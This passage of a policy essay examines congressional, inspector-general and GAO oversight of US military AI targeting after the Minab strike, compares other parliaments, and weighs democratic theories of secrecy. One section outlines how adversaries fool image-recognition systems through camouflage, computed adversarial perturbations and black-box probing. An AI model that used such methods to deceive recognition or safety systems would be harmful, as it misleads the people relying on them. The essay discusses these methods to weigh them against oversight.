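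The bill's rules on AI could give later inquiries more information. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the proposed controls would extend to the decision-support systems used to plan strikes in Iran, which the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate text would require the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that covered systems work as expected in realistic conditions. The administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The House version asks the Pentagon to revise its own directive and lets it decide more of the details.

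Senators had also introduced separate bills with more specific requirements. Elissa Slotkin's bill would make the Pentagon show that an AI system for using force makes no more errors than trained people. Adam Schiff's calls for tests with a realistic number of civilians present. Just Security notes that none of the bills fully defines meaningful human control or specifies how much time an operator needs to exercise it. Without a required minimum time, an approval after 20 seconds could formally count as human judgement.

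Waivers would weaken such rules further. Slotkin's bill lets the defence secretary set aside a restriction in "extraordinary circumstances". Michael Klare, who writes on military technology, told Responsible Statecraft that the conditions were strict but that the Pentagon could always bypass Congress if determined.

The November elections may matter more than any of this. Legal 500 reports that Democrats were poised to win both chambers of Congress by wide margins and had promised intense oversight of the Pentagon. If they win, the people who wrote the letters would chair the committees from January 2027 and could subpoena the same documents. The administration might still resist in court, so a change of majority would not guarantee publication.

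### The Lantos hearing

On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that holds hearings but cannot act on bills, examined what military AI means for human rights. The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), raised the concern that people were losing meaningful control over life-and-death decisions. Witnesses warned that human approval might not be enough to keep that control (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

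The five listed witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Nobody on the list represented the Pentagon or Palantir. The commission put informed arguments about the risks on the public record, but no witness could say what Maven had shown the officers who prepared the Minab strike.

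### What the inspectors found

The Pentagon's inspector general can examine matters that a public hearing cannot, because the office may read classified files and interview staff. The defence secretary can block an inquiry on certain security grounds, but he must tell Congress. In May 2026 the inspector general reviewed the department's work on civilian harm, which Hegseth had cut back heavily. The office also began examining whether the boat strikes had followed proper rules, according to Hindustan Times.

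The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined how the Pentagon supervises AI. It reported on 14 October that the division in charge of "responsible AI" had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 actions in the Pentagon's own plan for responsible AI were incomplete. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter, Military Times reports.

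GAO also questioned officials from ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the product in operations, which is not necessarily a bad sign, since proper testing includes finding risks. More worryingly, four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the product once it was in use. An error rate measured in the laboratory can rise in snow or desert, and users may not notice without monitoring.

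The ten projects reviewed are too few to represent the more than 300 under way, and some were at an early stage. The principles also have little force, because a project can depart from them without breaking a binding rule. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," said Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

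Hegseth argues against slowing down because America is in a race. He said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". GAO disputes the assumption that oversight slows the Pentagon down, and argues that filling the posts would help it adopt AI faster. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO's auditors that they had run into problems during the council's absence that more collaboration might have eased. Their accounts support GAO's point about coordination, though serious testing would still delay some systems.

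The Pentagon agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and address the staffing shortage. It had carried out neither by 22 October, though only eight days had passed. But the problem dated back to at least 2022, when GAO reported that the department was still working out which of its parts were responsible for what in AI.

Three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, had complained on 21 September that the Pentagon was putting AI adoption ahead of governance. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reports their concern that these priorities may have led to faulty operations. GAO's findings support the complaint about priorities. They do not show that understaffing caused any particular strike to go wrong, because the auditors studied how the department develops and supervises AI, not how officers chose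 targets.

### A renamed office that publishes less

The office that employs the responsible-AI staff changed twice in little more than a year. Until 2025 the chief digital and AI officer reported to the deputy secretary of defence. The Pentagon then moved the office under its head of research and engineering. Some analysts feared that the move would sideline the office's work, but Andrew Mapes, a senior official there, said it helped the office deliver AI more quickly, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).

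In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the Pentagon renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office. The new name reflects no change in the technology or the law, but the redesigned website removed information. By late November its leadership page listed only the office's head, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy, Mapes.

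Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that spokespeople would not confirm who was running the Maven programme. An unnamed source said that Colonel Molly Solsbury, whom the Pentagon had appointed only that summer, no longer held the job and that several other senior posts were empty.

The Pentagon could have reasons to withhold names during a reorganisation, and Stanley promised that existing programmes would continue uninterrupted. A missing web page also matters less than a missing investigation. But naming the person who runs Maven would not reveal how it finds targets, and a committee cannot question the responsible official without knowing who that is.

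### When a supplier sets the limits

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, tried to restrict military AI through its contract. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to give up contract terms that barred mass surveillance within the United States and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI, and Anthropic sued.

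"Any lawful use" permits a great deal because Congress has set few limits. Lyngaas reports that American law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but does not explicitly limit where AI may be used in the targeting cycle. Defenders of the company's position can argue that a maker knows its product's weaknesses and may refuse to sell it for uses it considers unsafe. Contract terms can also take effect in weeks, while Congress may debate a bill for years.

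However, voters did not choose Anthropic's executives and cannot remove them. A government that accepts such terms gives a private company some say over military policy, and a different company might use the same power to demand looser rules or protect its profits. Commanders also have reason to fear that a supplier could object in the middle of a war. These are good reasons for Congress to set the limits, but they do not justify punishing a company for declining the Pentagon's terms instead of buying elsewhere. The Pentagon could reply that a model already built into Maven was hard to replace.

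The dispute partly supports Patel's scepticism. In 2025 she predicted that technology companies were unlikely to restrain the government, because they were eager to sell it AI and opposed regulation. One company did try to restrain it, and the government turned to another. The public learned of the terms for the military's use of the model only because the negotiations broke down.

Anthropic's two limits would not have prevented the strike on Minab, since neither covered software that ranks targets for a human to approve. Just Security links the dispute to a broader funding imbalance that favours speed and lethality over AI that could help protect civilians. In May 2026 the case was still in court, and Hegseth had called Anthropic's chief executive an "ideological lunatic". The presidential memorandum of June barred suppliers from disabling models that the military had deployed. The Senate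 committee's draft bill addresses human judgement over weapons, but the Arms Control Association finds its protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in other Democratic proposals.

### What other parliaments are told

Other democracies give their lawmakers different powers before and after a military operation.

| Country | Before an operation | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
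| United States | The president may act first but must report to Congress within 48 hours | Committees can issue subpoenas, generally with the majority's support |
| Germany | Parliament must normally approve an armed deployment | A quarter of the defence committee's members can force an inquiry |
| United Kingdom | The government decides, though by custom the House of Commons usually has a debate | Committees take evidence, but ministers largely control what officials disclose |
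| Netherlands | The government must inform parliament of most missions abroad | A majority can open an inquiry that hears witnesses under oath |
| Israel | The cabinet decides on war and notifies a parliamentary committee | Members of that committee question officials in secret |

German lawmakers have the strongest formal position. The government's request for approval must describe the mission, its area, legal basis, duration and cost, and the number and capabilities of the troops. The law does not specifically require the request to describe the software the troops will use to find targets. The budget committee also reviews defence contracts worth more than 25 million euros, so its members may learn that the army is buying an AI system without learning how officers will use it.

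Germany's power of inquiry matters more after a mistake. In September 2009 a German colonel near Kunduz in Afghanistan called in an American air strike on two fuel lorries that the Taliban had seized. It killed around a hundred people, many of them civilians. The defence minister at first denied that any civilians had died, and later resigned from the cabinet. The parliament's defence committee turned itself into a committee of inquiry, which could summon witnesses and demand documents. Under the same rule, the Democrats on the US Senate Armed Services Committee, who held 13 of its 27 seats, could have opened an inquiry into Minab in March.

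British lawmakers have examined military AI in public but have less power over particular operations. A House of Lords committee held months of hearings on AI in weapons and published *Proceed with Caution* in 2023. The committee found that the government's practice fell short of its promises and pressed the government to define an autonomous weapon. The inquiry dealt with policy, not who had approved a given target. The government also refuses to comment on its special forces, which no parliamentary committee routinely oversees, so lawmakers would be unlikely to learn of any AI those forces used.

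A parliament can be misled when its government depends on an ally, as happened in the Netherlands. In June 2015 Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the explosion killed at least 70 civilians. Soon afterwards the defence minister told parliament that she knew of no civilian deaths from Dutch strikes. The government confirmed its role only in 2019, after Dutch journalists exposed it. An independent commission reported in 2025 that parliament had received incorrect information and that the Dutch had relied heavily on American intelligence about the target.

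Software makes that dependence more likely. In 2025 NATO bought a version of Maven for its military command, so officers from Germany, Britain and the Netherlands may work with recommendations from a system that their own parliaments did not buy. If a Dutch member of parliament asked her minister how the program ranked a target, the minister might not know, and the answer might have to come from NATO, Palantir or an American agency that supplied the data.

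Israel's parliament receives much of its military information in closed sessions, and military censors can stop newspapers from publishing sensitive details. Israeli courts have been more willing than American ones to hear cases about targeting. In 2006 Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the army must judge each targeted killing on its own facts, with well-founded information about the person, and that an independent investigation must follow. If the officers' account of 20-second checks on the names Lavender produced is accurate, it is hard to see how they could meet the court's standard. A judge would need the army's records of the checks to decide that, and those records remain secret.

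## How much secrecy about military AI can a democracy accept?

Armed forces have good reason to keep some information about military AI from parliaments and courts. In 2023 satellite images showed car tyres on the wings of Russian bombers at Engels air base. Schuyler Moore of US Central Command later explained that "a lot of computer vision models" have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on top (The Defense Post, 2024). According to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*, the Russians wanted to confuse missiles that find a target by matching it to stored images.

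### What an enemy could do with the details

The best argument for secrecy is that anyone who learns what a recognition system responds to can deceive it. By June 2026 Russia was painting military vehicles with vivid stripes to keep Ukrainian drones from recognising them. Todd Humphreys, whose laboratory at the University of Texas published *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), said the vehicles no longer looked like the images the AI was trained on. Engineers would have to retrain it on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles. If Ukraine published how often its drones recognised striped and plain vehicles, Russia would know whether the stripes worked.

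An enemy with a copy of the model could design a disguise against it on a computer. Lohn, Khan and colleagues, in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, explain that an attacker can use a network's parameters to calculate which changes to an image will make the network misclassify it. Researchers once used such a method to design and print a plastic turtle that a vision program labelled a rifle.

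Militaries also need to keep their intelligence sources and targeting rules secret. If an inquiry revealed that an intercepted call had led analysts to a rocket store, the enemy would stop using that phone. If a force announced that it would risk at most five civilian deaths to kill a junior commander, he could protect himself by keeping six civilians nearby.

These arguments don't justify secrecy about everything. Nobody has suggested that Russia needed a copy of an American model to come up with the idea of using tyres. FlightGlobal (2020) describes attacks that need no inside knowledge, because the attacker feeds a system different inputs and watches for failures. Secrecy slows these attacks but does not stop them. Humphreys also expected any particular paint scheme to work only briefly, so a secret about a weakness loses much of its value once engineers have fixed it.

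### What citizens cannot judge

Citizens pay for the weapons and elect the people who order strikes. Sagar argues in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* that elections, public opinion and public debate can control a government only if citizens have the information to judge it. He is especially worried about officials who defend a policy with evidence they refuse to show. For example, US attorney general Alberto Gonzales said warrantless surveillance had been "extremely helpful" against terrorism but that he could not give public examples because the programme was secret.

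Citizens are in the same position when officials say that AI makes strikes more precise but keep the test results classified. A government could reasonably say nothing about accuracy. But if it uses a system's accuracy to win public support, it should publish at least the overall test result.

Secrecy also protects mistakes. In her essay for Just Security, Ashley Deeks writes that it can encourage sloppiness and groupthink even among well-meaning officials, because nobody with a different view examines their work. It also does not always keep information from the enemy. Iran knew that the building in Minab was a school, but American voters and most of their representatives did not know that an American database still listed it as a military site.

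### Secrets that people know exist

*Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) offers a way to compare secrets without knowing what they contain. A secret is shallow if outsiders know that officials are withholding something, and deep if they don't know there is a secret at all. The Pentagon's report on Minab is a shallow secret, which is why senators could demand it. Lavender was close to a deep one until journalists described it in 2024, because most people outside the Israeli military had no reason to ask about it.

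Most secrets fall between the two. Pozen judges their depth by how many people know, what kinds of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it. He gives the example of a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign leader. If a few Justice Department lawyers hear of it, the public still knows nothing, but the plot is more likely to fail because those lawyers have a different job and may object.

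By these measures, AI can make targeting secrets deeper. If 20 people do work that once took 2,000, far fewer people can notice a problem, object or tell an inspector. The kinds of people involved also matter. Central Command's civilian-harm team, whose job was to look at the same targets from a different perspective, shrank from ten people to one.

One weakness of the distinction, when applied to military AI, is that it depends on somebody having the information. The military said it had no way of knowing whether AI had helped select the target of the al-Qaim strike. Officials cannot disclose what nobody recorded, so a duty to keep records has to come before any duty to publish them.

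The other weakness is that people may know a secret exists and still be unable to uncover it. Senators knew about the Minab report for months but could not make the Pentagon release it. Condon, a law professor at Seton Hall University, points out that shallow secrets can also conceal illegal conduct.

### Public policy, secret details

The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson proposed a stricter test in their 1996 book *Democracy and Disagreement*. A government may keep the details of a policy secret, but it must disclose the policy itself and the fact that it is withholding details. Citizens can then debate the policy beforehand and review the details afterwards.

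Under this test, a government that let software rank people for killing would have to disclose and defend that decision, though it could keep the names on the list secret. The test would be too easy to pass if vague announcements were enough. The Pentagon openly uses AI and promises "appropriate levels of human judgment", but citizens can't tell from this whether an approval takes 10 minutes or 20 seconds. Pozen calls this the problem of specification, meaning that hardly any secret is deep if it is described generally enough.

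Policy can be hard to separate from detail. Israeli commanders reportedly accepted a list they believed was 10 per cent wrong. The score that put a man on the list was arguably a detail, and a man who knew it might have changed his habits to stay below it. But the decision to accept one mistake in ten was a policy, and knowing it would not have helped a fighter avoid detection, so a government can publish the error rate it tolerates without publishing the cut-off score.

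Under Immanuel Kant's test of publicity, an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its guiding principle could not survive being made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the test applies to the principle, not the action, which may allow the action to be kept secret. A commander can hide the time of an attack and still defend the rule she followed in planning it. But if she could not tell the public that she accepts target lists on which one name in ten is mistaken, that is a reason to doubt the rule.

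Sagar objects that even giving reasons for a secret can reveal it. Intelligence agencies sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a programme exists, and they have to do this even when there is no programme, because otherwise an enemy could infer from a refusal that there is one. The executive also decides how much harm an explanation would do, so it can excuse itself from explaining or explain too vaguely to inform anyone.

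His main example was the total budget of the American intelligence agencies, which officials had refused to publish for decades. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, had warned that publishing a single figure would start a debate about what it covered and soon bring out the details. But in 2007, the year Sagar's article appeared, Congress ordered the government to publish the total, and it has done so every year since without having to publish the details. This is a reason not to let the officials who keep a secret be the only judges of the harm disclosure would do, though one case does not show that every such warning is exaggerated.

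### Who watches the cleared overseers?

The usual compromise is to share secrets with a few trusted lawmakers or judges. Sagar doubts that this works, because the executive controls what they see and judges usually defer to its predictions of harm. Most members of the Senate Intelligence Committee learned about the warrantless surveillance from the press. The problem seems to persist, since the House Intelligence Committee's bill for 2027 would forbid agencies from hiding financial information from their oversight committees, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*.

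Better access would not meet Sagar's deeper objection. An ordinary committee is useful partly because any member who discovers an abuse can tell the public. A secret committee has to forbid this, so its majority decides what becomes public. A majority from the president's party may protect him, while one from the other party may release only what embarrasses him. Citizens cannot tell which is happening, because the overseers also work in secret.

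The American elections of November 2026 will change which of these dangers is greater. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and hold a 56–44 majority in the new Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They take over the committees on 3 January 2027, and Adam Smith and Jack Reed are likely to chair the two armed services committees (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026). Democrats could then demand the Minab report, but they could also publish an officer's complaint about Maven while withholding tests in which Maven did well.

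Sagar can be partly answered for some questions about AI. Each party could choose its own team of cleared engineers, and both teams could run the same stored target folders through the same software and publish only the error rates. If the rates matched, citizens would have better grounds for trust than one committee's assurance. But this would work only for things engineers can measure, such as how often the software fails, and the teams could still disagree about whether a strike was worth the risk.

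Sagar concludes that democracies in practice depend on leaks. Military AI fits this conclusion, since most of what the public knows about Lavender, and about Maven's part in the Minab strike, came from unnamed officials. But leaks are an unreliable safeguard, because readers cannot check what an anonymous official says. The law professor Eric Posner, reviewing Sagar's later book in *Rahul Sagar's Secret Leaks Reviewed by Eric Posner*, says the founders of the United States expected the executive to keep secrets better than a divided Congress, which would leak. On that view, giving more people access to secrets makes leaks more likely, and how closely a fact is guarded should depend on what it would reveal.

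### Seven facts about a targeting system

The table applies these arguments to seven facts that a military might want to withhold. The last column is a proposal, not a description of current law.

| Fact | What an enemy gains | What overseers lose without it | Who could safely know, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| That AI helped choose a target | Very little, except perhaps a hint of how analysts found it | The reason to ask about software at all | The public, within weeks of the strike |
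| Which system | Little from a platform's name, but more from the name of a commercial model that the enemy can also test | The chance to connect similar errors in different strikes | The public for the platform, and inspectors for the exact model and version |
| Tested error rate | Little from an average, but much from rates for each kind of weather or disguise | Any idea of how many mistakes to expect | The public for a yearly average, and inspectors for the breakdown at once |
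| Review time per target | Little for buildings, but for moving targets an idea of how long it has to escape | A way to tell a real check from a formality | The public for yearly figures on planned targets, and committees for the rest |
| Data sources | Phones to stop using and informants to look for | The ability to spot old or duplicated information | The public for general types and typical age, and inspectors for each source |
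| Thresholds | How far it must lower a score, or how many civilians to keep nearby | Knowledge of how much risk commanders chose to accept | Committees before use, and the public once the force has replaced them |
| Model details | A way to calculate disguises | The ability to test the software independently | Cleared engineers on military premises, but not the public while the model is in use |

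The first row has a precedent. Moore disclosed AI's part in the strikes of 2 February 2024 later that month, in Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*. It is hard to see why a similar statement about Minab would be more dangerous. Officials may volunteer such facts mainly when they expect praise, which is a reason to require disclosure after failures too.

Whether to publish limits on civilian deaths is the hardest question. An enemy could exploit a published limit by using civilians as shields, but citizens have a strong claim to know how many bystanders their forces are prepared to kill. A government could publish the rank of the officer who may accept each level of risk, and release old limits once they have been replaced, but citizens would still have to trust a committee during the war.

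Facts that are harmless separately can also reveal secrets when combined. If a force published weekly error rates and the dates of its software updates, an enemy could tell which update had defeated its camouflage. Publishing yearly averages would avoid this, but citizens would learn of a sudden rise in errors much later.

### Six kinds of oversight

Pozen suggests that officials who cannot tell the public about a plan in advance should consult Congress. If they cannot do that, they should consult other agencies or, failing that, more people within their own. He also recommends that the government report the kinds of action it takes, its reasons and its legal authority, without the particulars of each action. *Secret Law*, a 2018 article in a Georgetown law journal, makes a related proposal that the scope of secret law should never be secret.

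| Arrangement | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared committees | The intelligence committees of Congress | They depend on the executive for information, and the majority controls what they release |
| Notice of each new high-risk use | The American law on covert action | A president can delay the notice |
| Independent inspectors with access to logs | Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner | They see only what the agency records and hands over |
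| Mandatory incident reports | The US Air Force's inquiries into crashes | Somebody has to notice the mistake |
| Delayed publication | Automatic declassification of American records after 25 years | It comes too late for the victims, and officials can claim exceptions |
| Aggregate statistics | Yearly figures on secret surveillance orders | They reveal little about any one case, and their value depends on who does the counting |

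The covert-action rules have failed before. In January 1986 President Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran in writing and told the CIA not to inform Congress, which found out in November after a Lebanese magazine exposed them. Notice of a new AI system would also come before anyone knew how officers would use it. It could show that the army had begun to rank people by score, but not that a year later reviews had fallen to 20 seconds.

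Inspectors could find that out by sampling the logs. Britain's commissioner can inspect the intelligence agencies without waiting for a complaint. But in 2019 MI5, the domestic security service, told the commissioner about serious problems with how it stored intercepted data. Its staff had known about some of these problems for three years. Inspectors of a targeting system would therefore need direct access to the logs, so that the unit under inspection did not choose which files they saw.

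After a serious crash, the US Air Force promises witnesses confidentiality in a safety inquiry and publishes the report of a separate inquiry. A military could do the same for AI. Analysts could report near misses without fear of punishment, and the public would still get an account of any strike that killed civilians by mistake. The defence bill that the House passed in July 2026 would create a programme to track and repair AI faults across the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The programme could help engineers even if the public never saw a report.

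The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham favoured delayed publication because the benefits of publicity outlast its harm. He made an exception for defence and foreign relations, where he could see no natural time limit. A limit may be easier to set for software than for diplomacy, because a cut-off score loses most of its value to an enemy once the force has replaced the model. Sagar warns that an administration can keep postponing release or protect its predecessors. In 2001 President George W. Bush issued an order giving sitting presidents more power to withhold former presidents' papers, and President Obama revoked the order in 2009.

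Delayed publication may still influence officials before it happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher David Luban, who thinks officials are more likely to make defensible policies if they expect the public to learn of them. A general who knew that her unit's review times would be published in two years would have a reason to ask about them now.

Statistics are easy to publish and reveal little to an enemy, but a government can choose definitions that make its record look better. In 2016 the Obama administration reported that 473 strikes outside war zones had killed between 64 and 116 civilians in seven years. Estimates by independent groups ranged from about 200 to 900. President Trump was able to cancel the reporting requirement in 2019 because it rested on a presidential order, not a law.

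Inspectors and statistics would work best together. Inspectors could check how the military compiles the figures and use unusual ones to decide where to look. Elected representatives should still decide how much risk is acceptable. The joint committee on AI that Deeks proposes would give them technical staff, but its prospects are unclear. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee, lost the Democratic leadership vote on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position.

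### Can oversight keep up?

An essay in War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, argues that a military cannot keep its present model of oversight and also use AI at full speed, because existing reviews are designed for decisions made at human speed. It proposes redesigning oversight with the help of AI. One program could search for precedents and warn of objections from allies, and another could challenge every recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds.

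The essay argues that some judgements should be left to people. In British practice, a legal adviser considers whether a force could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. Suppose a commander responsible for many deaths is also in secret talks about a ceasefire. Killing him may be lawful but still ruin the talks, and no formula settles whether killing him or preserving the talks matters more. The essay calls on allied governments to agree now on which decisions people must make, before armies build the software into all their procedures.

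A program that challenges recommendations could catch errors that tired reviewers miss. But if it relied on the same outdated database as the program it was checking, it would probably accept the same mistake, so it would need independent evidence, such as recent commercial satellite images. The author admits that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves, and that software may narrow the choices before a commander sees them.

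The essay also overstates how hard the problem is by treating the 86-second average interval between strikes on the first day of the Iran war as the time available for each decision. Many people can review targets at once, so a force with 63 reviewers could give each of 1,000 targets half an hour in a single eight-hour shift. A shortage of reviewers would be the result of someone's decision about how many to employ.

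The pace of targeting is therefore partly a political choice. A legislature could pay for more reviewers, limit how many targets each one handles in a day, or require a recent image of every building on a planned list. The best objection, that an enemy will not wait, is true for a missile already in flight or a launcher about to fire, but much less convincing for a building that has been in the files for years. A legislature could set different minimum review times for fixed and moving targets, and debate the rule for fixed ones in public, since an enemy would gain little from knowing how long an officer must look at a photograph.
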